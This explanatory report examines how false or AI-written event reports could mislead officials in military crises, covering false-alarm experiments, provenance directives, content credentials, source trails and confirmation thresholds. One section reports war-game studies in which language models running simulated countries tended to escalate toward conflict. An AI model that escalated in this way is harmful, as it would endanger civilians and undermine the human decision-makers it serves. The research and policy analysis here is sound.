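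The notes do not give the number of participants or show whether people who heard about false alarms launched less often than people who didn't, which is the most important comparison here. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, scheduled for release in December 2025, so other researchers may be able to make that comparison.

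The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to what a president would do. Nobody launched during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and people who play through a nuclear crisis in a headset may assume that the game is about launching. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a caveat is enough protection on its own. A person who has already accepted that missiles are coming has to weigh the words "this may be a false alarm" under time pressure.

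The simulation also does not show whether another officer in Petrov's position would have done what he did. Petrov had to judge whether a warning was real, while the participants had to choose how to respond to one. The students and most of the policy professionals had probably never worked in a warning centre.

### What the options leave out

In a later survey experiment, Weiner tested whether people in a nuclear crisis remember that they can choose not to launch. Some participants saw only a list of nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others saw a similar list that included "don't launch." More of the second group declined to launch, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Without that option, some people who picked the strike with the fewest deaths seem to have wanted no strike at all but did not think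 to ask for that.

Adding an option can also push people the other way. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the naval officer Daniel Post and their colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Some people refused to strike when the choice was between no strike and one nuclear strike. Many of them chose the smaller strike when the researchers offered two, one that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a worse alternative makes an otherwise unacceptable option look attractive.

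The participants were members of the public answering questions at home, and none had to evaluate a report. But an event report also gives its reader a set of possibilities. If an alert about the port names two groups that might have attacked it and doesn't mention the possibility of an accident, a minister may compare the two groups without asking whether there was an attack. Adding "accident" and "cause unknown" to the alert would take a vendor almost no effort. None of these studies tested this, though Weiner's result suggests it might help.

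Jablanski and colleagues assumed that an angry public can push a leader towards war, but had little evidence for it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. This supports the last step of the argument, that public opinion influences officials. A false report would still have to change public opinion before the facts came out.

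Public information can also contradict a government's account. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, study how commercial satellite images affect support for leaders, and argue that the companies selling them give the public an alternative source of information. That may restrain a leader who wants to exaggerate a threat. But these companies can be drawn into a conflict. Early in Russia's invasion, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked several of them for high-resolution images "in real time" to help his country's forces (CNAS, *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky*, 2022). Russia would have had little reason to trust reassuring images from a company that had agreed.

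### Two grades that disagree

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested how people use the Admiralty code's separate grades for source and information. In two experiments, 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rated the accuracy, trustworthiness and usefulness of information with different combinations of grades. Participants repeated some of the ratings, which let the researchers check whether each person was consistent.

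They were less consistent when one grade was high and the other low. An analyst might therefore accept such a report in the morning and doubt an identical one in the afternoon, with no new evidence. Many dangerous reports have this mix of grades. The hacked Associated Press tweet came from an excellent source but made a doubtful claim, while an unknown account that posts the first genuine video of an attack is a weak source with a credible claim.

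Analysts who assign the grades seem to avoid such combinations. The code requires them to judge the source and the information separately, but research going back to the 1970s, including work by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu in 2023, suggests that they often don't. They may judge a report's credibility partly by the reliability of its source. Readers who don't know this will count the same evidence twice, as happens in circular reporting, even if only one analyst graded the report. Suppose a good source multiplies the odds that a report is true by five, and independent support for the claim would multiply them by five again. If the second grade is based only on the first, the reader will multiply the odds by 25 when the evidence justifies five.

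Other experiments suggest that analysts are less likely to revise a judgement in light of a source's reliability when they have a lot to read. The version with more material also used a finer scale of reliability, so volume may not fully explain the difference. If volume does contribute, a government that attaches reliability grades to thousands of automatic alerts should expect its analysts to use those grades less than they would with a dozen reports.

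### When searching makes things worse

An officer who doubts an alert will probably look it up online. Aslett, Sanderson and their colleagues found that searching online made ordinary readers more likely to believe false news. In the first of five experiments described in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), they showed 3,006 Americans popular articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging whether each article was true. Fact checks seldom exist that early, so six professional fact-checkers rated the articles at the same time, and the researchers treated the most common rating as correct.

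Encouraging people to search raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or 19%, which implies a rise from about 30% to 36%. In a second experiment, each person judged an article before and after searching, and the share who believed it rose by 7.1 points. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs the other way.

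Searching still raised belief by 6.6 points when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later. The effect was about the same in June 2020 for false articles on COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily.

In the last experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google search results. Those who saw lower-quality results were more likely to believe the false articles. Aslett and colleagues think this is partly due to data voids, the gaps in reliable information that have also misled chatbots. Publishers of false stories repeat distinctive phrases and copy from one another, so searching for one of those phrases turns up several sites that seem to confirm the story. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so it seems to raise confidence in what those sources publish, whether true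 or false.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result. In its experiment, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had not believed the videos much at first, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. Better information may also have been available about those videos than about a day-old news article.

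The participants in both studies were members of the public, and an analyst trained to trace a claim to its origin should do better. An officer in a hurry is more likely to search online for "explosion port" and count the results, which may all come from the dockworker's post. The officer will then feel justified in being more confident, which makes a hurried check more dangerous than a note that nobody has checked the claim yet.

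### When a model plays the leader

Some widely reported experiments test language models rather than people. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries and found that all of them tended to escalate. Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer ones in command during simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests which choices models tend to favor in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

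These experiments would matter a great deal if a government let a model make such decisions or asked it for advice on them. They are little help in judging the danger from false event reports, where a person makes the decision. How cautious a model is in a war game doesn't show how accurately it would read a cargo manifest or summarise news. Conversely, Payne points out that surveys of what people think about AI in nuclear crises can't show how the AI itself would reason.

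Results from war games are also easy to misread. A forum post about Payne's study is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident than by AI decisions*. Its writer says the title reports the study accurately but expects sensible readers to find it suspicious. How often accidents happen in a game depends on its designer's rules and may have little to do with how often they happen in the world.

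### Expertise, stakes or time

The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, while most participants playing the president in Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality study launched, and Aslett's searchers became more credulous. Expertise could explain part of this difference. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft than the public, and Horowitz and Kahn also found that skilled participants changed their answers less. But the virtual-reality study included policy professionals, so general knowledge of national security evidently doesn't guarantee that people will resist a false warning. Skill at the specific task, such as telling a fake video from a real one, probably helps more.

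The effect of the stakes is harder to assess because none of the experiments had real ones. The cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course grade. Virtual reality makes the danger feel closer, but that wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. Fear of killing millions by mistake gives a president a reason to wait, but the simulation may have made participants think more about losing the missiles, which is a reason to hurry.

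Time pressure probably contributes, but people can go wrong without it. Searching misled Aslett's participants even though they did not face the seven-second limit that some of Horowitz and Kahn's did. In the aircraft test, harder rounds increased switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers made rounds harder by both hiding more of the aircraft and shortening the time, so the result does not show how much time pressure mattered.

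The quality of the available evidence may explain more than any of these. In the easier rounds, cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the AI was wrong. Aslett's participants also checked, but their search results often repeated the falsehood. The people in the headsets had a few minutes and little means of checking whether the warning was true. If this explanation is right, giving officers something reliable to check against, as NORAD's staff had in 1979, will achieve more than telling them to be sceptical.

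### Testing a source trail

None of the experiments described here gave officials AI-written event reports with and without a source trail, meaning a list of the original items behind each claim. Such a test would be closer to the problem than tests that use pictures of aircraft. Watch officers and analysts would receive a series of reports about an invented crisis, some true and some false. Half would see only the finished text, while the other half would also see the source trail, which might show that "explosions have struck the port" rested on three posts, two of which repeated the first.

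The researchers should record what participants do as well as what they believe, since closing a gate is sensible even when the report is weak. Some of the true reports should rest on a single post, because a trail that shows how thin the evidence is might also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Another group could receive the same reports in an official intelligence format with no mention of AI, as commanders apparently did in the case of the Chinese ship. Comparing that group with one that knew about the AI would help separate automation bias from not knowing where a report came from.

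The number of officials needed depends on how much a trail helps. If a share p₁ of participants would act wrongly on a false report without a trail, and p₂ with one, the number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect whether the trail cut wrongful action from 40% to 25%, an experiment would need about 149 people in each group, or nearly 300 in all. With 74 analysts, the number in Kelly's experiments, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of about 30 percentage points or more. Giving each person many reports would reduce the number of people needed, but several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

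Recruiting 300 watch officers would be difficult for a university but not for a defence ministry. Armed forces already hold exercises in which staff respond to invented events, and a ministry could add source trails for half of them.

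## Proposed rules on provenance and confirmation

American intelligence agencies must already attach something like a source trail to their finished analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, has issued several directives on provenance, the record of where an item came from and what people or software did to it. These rules are stricter than the story of the Chinese ship might suggest, but ODNI wrote most of them for considered assessments, few of which reach officials in the first hour of a crisis.

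### What analysts must tell their readers

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note should point to the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form, and a single tweet can count as a source. An analyst who learned of the explosions from a news site that quoted the dockworker should therefore cite the dockworker.

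The analyst must also describe whatever affects the quality of a source, such as its age, its access to the event and the possibility of deception. The directive encourages but does not require her to summarise the sourcing as a whole and identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". That is a pity, because a reader would learn from the summary that three reports came from one post.

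The directive lets an agency send out urgent analysis without its sources if it reissues the analysis with them within 30 days, but a conflict can end sooner than that. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted four days. The directive also covers only products that an agency's analysts have created, that the agency has reviewed or validated, and that it sends to readers outside the agency. A commercial alert forwarded by a watch officer and the Marines' voice report to the Pentagon do not seem to qualify.

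Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions, and to consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. An analyst who followed it would mention a possible accident at the port as well as a possible attack. The directive also requires analysts to deliver their work in time for it to be used.

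The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Analysts can judge an event likely on thin evidence, so the directive bars them from stating the two in the same sentence. But according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, the guidance has been hard to apply because the directive never defined the confidence levels. Two agencies can therefore write "moderate confidence" and mean different things.

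### Whether the rules cover AI

Neither directive mentions AI, but ODNI has since issued two documents that do. The first, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 of December 2024, explains how to cite open sources and AI tools. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told the outlet that the standard applies to analysis from all kinds of sources. It should therefore cover an assessment that mixes shipping records with intercepts.

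The newsletter Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. When a language model writes a summary, the model's version and the wording of the prompt both matter, because changing either can change the result. If a company resells another party's data, the citation should identify the original owner, where the data is held and any changes to it. Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions.

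These requirements address several errors that aggregators make, but an analyst can only cite what a vendor discloses. A separate ODNI policy, the *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), may help because it requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to find out where the data they buy came from and how it was aggregated. An agency could meet that duty by refusing to buy alerts that don't show the posts they are based on.

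The second document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025), covers AI in general. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the software's recommendations, and they remain accountable for the result.

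The duty to inform recipients does not apply if informing them would endanger an operation, a source or security. It also does not apply to free AI tools that an agency uses unmodified on the same terms as the public. If the chatbot in the Chinese ship case was a government system and the analyst's unit fell under the directive, readers should have seen a mark unless secrecy prevented it. If it was a free public chatbot, the directive required no mark, although giving it secret intercepts would surely have broken other rules.

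ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directives 203, 206 and 505 and Standard 206-01, with a note that the agencies' policies are under review. Directive 505 takes its minimum safeguards from National Security Memorandum 25, which, according to the senators who asked about the ship, the administration has revoked, so it is uncertain how much of the directive still works as intended.

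### What a signed picture proves

A directive can oblige an analyst to record where a picture came from, but it can't oblige the dockworker. Content credentials try to solve this by attaching the record to the picture itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a technical standard for them. It works roughly like this:

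1. The camera records details such as the device and the time in a "manifest", together with a hash of the image.
2. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to a named signer, such as the camera's manufacturer.
3. If an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest that records the crop, refers back to the first and carries the program's own signature.
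4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether it trusts the bodies that issued the certificates.

Once a picture is cropped, the camera's original hash no longer matches it. The reader then has to trust that the editing program checked the original and recorded the change accurately.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows whose key made each signature and that nobody has altered the file since the last one, but not whether a caption is true. Suppose a photographer takes a signed picture of the burning fuel tank and a stranger posts it with the words "missile strike on the port". The checks all succeed, because the picture is genuine and the caption isn't part of the signed file. If the photographer had put the false caption in the manifest before signing it, the checks would still succeed, and would show only who had signed the claim. A fake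 can also pass the checks if somebody plays it on a screen and films it with a signing camera.

A missing credential is even weaker evidence, since many phones don't add one and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. Suppose 5% of genuine videos from a crisis carry valid credentials and no fakes do. Credentials would then be missing from 95% of genuine videos and 100% of fakes, so their absence should barely change anyone's mind about whether a video is genuine. A government that discarded all footage without credentials would lose 19 of every 20 genuine videos.

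Credentials are more useful when the signers are few and known to the reader. If satellite companies signed their images, an analyst could detect a doctored copy within seconds. Defence ministries could also sign their statements. In the case of the fake remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler, signatures would have helped readers only if the news agency had normally signed its stories and the hackers had not gained access to its signing key.

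### A trail that counts origins

The most useful provenance for an event report may be the number of independent origins behind each claim. The table shows what a source trail for the port might contain ten minutes after the dockworker's post. Its items and format are invented.

| Item | Time | Claim | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dockworker's post | 02:04 | Two bangs near the port | What he heard |
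| 2. Stranger's reply | 02:06 | The port is under attack | Item 1 |
| 3. Resident's video | 02:09 | A flash and a fire | Her own camera |
| 4. News site | 02:12 | Explosions, possible attack | Items 1 and 2 |
| 5. Post in another language | 02:13 | Explosions and an attack | Unknown |
| 6. AI summary | 02:14 | Explosions have struck the port | Items 1 to 5 |

The software counts origins by following each item back until it reaches one that draws on no other. Items 1 and 3 are origins. Item 5 may be a third origin or a translation of item 1, so the count for an explosion is "two or three". In general, if the software finds r origins and cannot trace u further items, the true number lies between r and r + u.

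It has to count origins for each claim, not only for each post. Three items mention an attack, but the stranger in item 2 added that word without having seen anything, and the news site copied it. The count for an attack is therefore "none or one". A summary short enough to fit on a phone screen could read "explosion: two or three origins; attack: none or one; cause unknown". A minister who read it would know most of what an analyst could tell him at that hour.

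The trail would have been just as useful for the Chinese ship, because it would have shown which part of the conclusion rested on the manifest and which on an intercept. Secrecy makes the trail harder to share but needn't rule it out. According to ODNI, Directive 206 lets an agency omit details from an endnote if a reader with the right access can still find the source elsewhere. With a line reading "intercept, held by another agency", officers in the Middle East would at least have known whom to call.

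### How sure to be before acting

A trail helps a reader to estimate how likely a report is to be true. A confirmation threshold then determines what the reader may do at that level of probability. The standard rule comes from comparing the expected costs of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the report is true, C_false the cost of acting on a false report, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a true one. The expected costs are:

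- If you act: (1 − p) × C_false
- If you don't: p × C_miss

Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is Schelling's ratio again, written as a probability instead of odds. Only the relative size of the two losses matters, so they can be in any unit. The losses below are invented and apply to a report that has a 50% chance of being true.

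| | Extra surveillance | Boarding a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false report | 1 | 19 |
| Cost of ignoring a true report | 9 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1/10 = 10% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Expected cost of acting at 50% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected cost of not acting at 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The same report justifies sending a drone to look at the ship but not sending armed men aboard. A government can therefore take some action before deciding whether to believe a report. The thresholds also give it some protection from errors in its own software. An aggregator that mistook three copies of a post for three witnesses might raise its estimate of the probability of an attack from 1% to 50%, but under these thresholds the mistake would lead only to a drone flight.

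The threshold depends on who estimates the harm of each mistake. The harm of ignoring a true report about the ship is only 1 if the navy can follow the ship and inspect the cargo later. An officer who thinks the components would vanish for good might set it at 19, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Two commanders can therefore agree about the intelligence but disagree about whether to board. It seems wise to debate these estimates before a crisis, because someone who already wants to board will be tempted to adjust them until the formula supports boarding. The estimated harm of acting wrongly should also include how the other side will respond to what it sees.

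The vocabulary of American intelligence fits these thresholds badly. Directive 203 gives each phrase a range, as ODNI sets out:

- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

The surveillance threshold of 10% falls within the range for "very unlikely". A minister who reads that an attack is very unlikely will probably turn to something else, even though he ought to order the drone if the probability is 18%. He can't tell 18% from 6% unless the analyst gives a number. The boarding would require "almost certain", not just "very likely". The directive doesn't link these terms to actions, so commanders would have to do that themselves.

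The formula also needs a real probability. The plausibility scores that Douglas and colleagues' system gives to earthquake posts are not probabilities, and neither is an unexplained "high confidence" from a vendor. A service could turn its scores into probabilities only by checking how often its past alerts at each score were true.

### A second source of a different kind

Most reports start below the threshold for a serious step and should need confirmation to reach it. Missile-warning centres required satellites and radar to agree, a rule known as dual phenomenology, because the two seldom fail for the same reason. Applied to open sources, this rule would mean that a second post never counts as confirmation, however many people share it. Confirmation would have to come from a source that could be wrong only for a different reason, such as a camera on the harbour wall, a seismometer or a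 telephone call to the harbour master.

Suppose a check passes every true report but exposes 80% of false ones. If the ship report, which starts at 50%, passes this check, the odds that it is true rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or 83%. That is still too low for a boarding. A second such check, if independent, would raise the odds to 25:1, or 96%, which is enough. If both checks relied on the same copy of the manifest, the second would add nothing, and the officers' confidence should stay at 83%.

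Douglas and colleagues built a working version of this idea for earthquakes, in which a model compares posts with official estimates of the damage. They require the outside data to match the posts in location, contain measurable signs of impact and be readable by software. They also warn against treating the data as the truth, since a post may differ from the estimate for a good local reason. A military system would also need a second source that bears on the specific claim used to justify action. A seismometer, for example, can confirm that something exploded without showing that anyone attacked.

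The rule makes the government more likely to miss a real attack. If two sources each independently detect 95% of real attacks, both will detect only about 90% of them, so waiting for both roughly doubles the share the government misses. Adding sensors can also produce more faults, as Technology for Global Security points out, because there are more machines that can fail.

The usual solution is to require less evidence for the first step than for later ones. During the Cold War, American warning staff held a "Missile Display Conference" whenever a sensor showed a possible launch or something unusual. According to Technology for Global Security, there were 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or about one every two and a half days. This rate was tolerable because officers only talked at a conference, and moving bombers required more evidence.

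### Signing off, labelling and asking

Most proposals also require a person to approve the report or the action. A person did so at every stage of the Chinese ship case, so approval is worth little unless the person has something to check and time to check it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop for nuclear weapons necessary but insufficient, because software can shape the information and options that the human sees. Approval would mean more if the officer had to open the original items and record which ones they had read, so that an inspector could check the record afterwards.

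Policy is moving towards less human involvement in at least one area. In June 2026 the Pentagon revised its principles on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The revised principles would allow AI to initiate an action while a human monitors it, whereas previously a human took the first step. The experiments on automation bias give reason to think people would be worse at stopping an action a machine has already begun than at deciding whether to begin it.

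Labels on AI-written reports are easy to add, and Directive 505 already requires them in many cases. But the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment treated advice from a machine almost exactly like advice from a person. A generic label such as "AI-assisted" will also become less informative as more reports carry it. The CIA recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and plans to put AI "coworkers" in its analysts' software, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). A more specific label, such as "AI summary of two posts; nobody has opened the originals", would remain informative even if nearly all reports involved AI.

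A government can also check a report by asking the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that might create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 each has had a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a permanently staffed office that exchanges messages such as notices of missile launches. These centers could also ask about a viral video, though no treaty provides for that.

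A denial through such a channel is more credible if it comes with evidence that can be checked, such as the harbour's own camera footage or an offer to let inspectors in, as China did for the Yinhe in 1993. Asking can also reveal what a government knows and how it found out, though this is hardly a concern when the source is a public post.

The message must also reach the people watching the screens. In 1995 Norway's notice of its rocket launch reached Moscow but not the radar operators. Participants in the 2018 workshop on social media raised the related problem of the sender not knowing whom to tell. One practitioner, imagining that a platform had found something very bad, said "who do we really tell is the question" (Technology for Global Security). Participants suggested that fire and emergency services, which have people and sensors on the spot, should check posts and publish what they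 find. The Arlington fire department did roughly that with the fake photograph of the Pentagon. In a port fire, the local fire brigade will usually know what is burning before any ministry does.

### Law, policy and proposals

Congress has put some duties into law, but they concern the software more than the reports it produces. The statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires policies on testing, documentation and audits of intelligence agencies' AI, including tools from outside suppliers. Each agency must also name a senior official to lead its AI work. An agency could meet these requirements and still use a system that sends out an event report with no record of its sources.

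Bills for the 2027 fiscal year would go further. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the floor calendar on 20 May 2026. According to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, the bill would require all AI outputs to carry a mark visible to every user, including military personnel. This is broader than the duty in Directive 505, which has exceptions. Kelly's amendments would also order a review of AI in targeting and a study of how AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation. Another provision would bar agency staff and cleared contractors from using secret information to bet on prediction markets, but it wouldn't apply to an outsider who edits a map.

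The House committee passed its own version in July. It would write the position of chief AI officer for the agencies into law and require them to disclose more about how they fund open-source work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

International commitments are much vaguer. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists traceability as a principle but specifies no format for it. In a 2022 UN working paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because an event report informs such a decision long before anyone executes it. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a wider American declaration on military AI contained similar language but that the final text did not.

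| Measure | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered sources in finished analysis | US policy (Directive 206) | Alerts, and up to 30 days in a crisis |
| Citations for AI tools and resold data | US policy (Standard 206-01) | What vendors won't disclose |
| Telling recipients about AI use | US policy (Directive 505) | Secret cases and free public tools |
| Testing and audits of agencies' AI | US law | Individual reports |
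| Visible marks on all AI outputs | Proposed in the Senate bill | What readers should do about a mark |
| Disclosure of generative AI behind nuclear options | Proposed by Shanahan | Conventional operations |
| Automatic "firebreaks" against nuclear escalation, regular reporting, independent audits | Proposed by Kimball | Whether rival states would agree |
| Counts of origins, the 10% and 95% thresholds, no confirmation by a second post | Hypothetical examples | Tests with real officers |

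### The case for moving faster

Critics of such rules can point out that delay also kills people. A base commander who waits for a second source before ordering everyone into shelters may still be waiting when the missile lands. Setting separate thresholds for different actions answers much of this objection. A false shelter warning does little harm, so warnings should go out even on a weak report, and a 95% rule for boardings would not delay them.

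Rules on provenance and confirmation are least useful when both mistakes are terrible and there are only minutes to choose. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner because they thought they were about to lose their ship. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, and there is no time to improve on a guess. The rules can then do little more than make sure that the one good piece of evidence, which on the Vincennes was the data from the ship's own combat system, reaches the captain in a form he will believe.

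A second objection is that rivals won't wait. CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) made this argument to technology companies on 30 June. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," reads his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, because no such approach exists. Under his plan, the CIA would take smart risks, experiment and correct its course. He had reason to complain about delay, since the agency used to need up to two years to buy a new system and at least nine more months to approve its security. It now aims to finish most purchases within six months.

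Ratcliffe was mostly talking about acquiring tools, and he is persuasive on that point. Analysts who can't get a good model may use a bad one, or a public one that no directive covers. But correcting course works only if the first mistake is reversible, and a boarding party that has exchanged fire with a Chinese crew can't undo that. His examples of success are also consistent with a high threshold. He credits the capture of Venezuela's president to intelligence that was "crystal clear" and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites to a "flawless" picture, and American forces chose when to act in both operations. He also told the audience that only people can decide which path to follow, so he and the advocates of sign-off disagree less than they might seem to.

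A state whose forces might not survive a first strike faces the most pressure from rivals. Its government will see any confirmation rule as helping its enemy, and may drop the rule when a crisis begins.

Strict rules could also drive leaders away from official reports. If the watch floor reports nothing until a second source arrives, a minister will look at his phone, where the story has been running for half an hour. Standard 206-01 may worsen this problem because it calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data (MeriTalk). That protects readers who have not heard a rumour, but it does not help a minister who has and wants to know what his own staff make of it. A prompt message that officials have seen the video, have found one origin and have no confirmation would serve him better than silence, even though it passes on unconfirmed material.

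Finally, an adversary can fake two sources as well as one. Suppose that false posts about an attack appear in 1% of crises, and a doctored satellite image in another 1%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in one crisis in 10,000. But if whoever plants the posts also doctors an image half the time, both will appear in one crisis in 200. The lower estimate assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but a deceiver who knows the confirmation rule will try to fake both.

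Governments can make false confirmation harder to arrange by not announcing which second source they will consult, and by preferring their own sensors to online sources. Hacking a news site is far easier than faking a reading on another navy's radar. A determined adversary could still set a real fire at the port to match the false posts. Satellite images would then correctly confirm that the port was burning, so the rule would protect officials only if it also required confirmation of who started the fire.
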